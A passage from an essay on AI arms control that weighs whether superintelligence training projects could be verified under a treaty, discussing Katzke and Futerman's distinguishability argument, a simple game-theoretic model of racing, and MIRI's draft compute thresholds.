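Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are much more optimistic. They cite research which found that arms control agreements are most likely to work when inspectors can easily distinguish the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy. If the two versions look alike, inspectors have to see more, and if the technology is widely used, they will come across other military secrets. AI in general fits neither condition well. But Katzke and Futerman claim that a superintelligence project would be "highly distinguishable from civilian AI applications", because it would need the largest datacentres and recognisable AI chips.

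They also argue that verification doesn't have to be perfect. In their model, two states would both rather hold back than race, but each will race if it expects the other to. Suppose each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state then does better by holding back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 9, that threshold would rise to 50%, and if it were worth more than 10, a state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. How good the inspections need to be therefore depends on whether governments believe they could control a superintelligence and profit from it.

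The claim that dangerous projects can be distinguished from ordinary commercial ones has become less convincing since December 2024. The largest datacentres now belong to or serve companies with enormous numbers of customers, and the leading American laboratories openly say that they are pursuing AGI or superintelligence. A dangerous project may therefore also be an ordinary commercial one. Katzke and Futerman note that their claim could fail if developers learned to train across scattered sites or if better algorithms made the runs much smaller. The search for hidden sites and the tendency of fixed limits to become outdated are reasons to take both possibilities seriously.

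Their claim would hold up better under a treaty. If governments had banned all large training runs, nobody would have a commercial excuse for one. Under MIRI's draft, the parties would assume that any unauthorised development above the limits was aimed at superintelligence. But the dangerous project would then stand out only because the ban had stopped all the harmless projects of that size.

### What else an early line would stop

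By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Under MIRI's draft treaty, people could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one of that size without an exemption. The draft allows exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing. A better general-purpose model for programmers or teachers would probably not qualify, because training it would improve the same abilities the treaty is meant to hold back.

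Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would forgo useful AI, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They consider these drawbacks justified because they regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable. Someone who thinks the risk is much smaller, or that it begins only at a thousand times more computing power, will mostly see the medicines and income the treaty would forgo. Evidence about today's models can't settle this disagreement, because the disagreement is about models that nobody has trained.

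An early threshold is easier to justify if crossing it leads to an inspection rather than an attack. If 100 datacentres were above the threshold and one of them housed an intolerable project, a government that attacked them all would destroy 99 harmless sites. If inspectors always recognised the dangerous site and correctly cleared 95% of the others, about six sites would remain under suspicion, five of them harmless. Inspectors could then examine those six much more closely if the dangerous run lasted long enough, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips would finish in 12 days.
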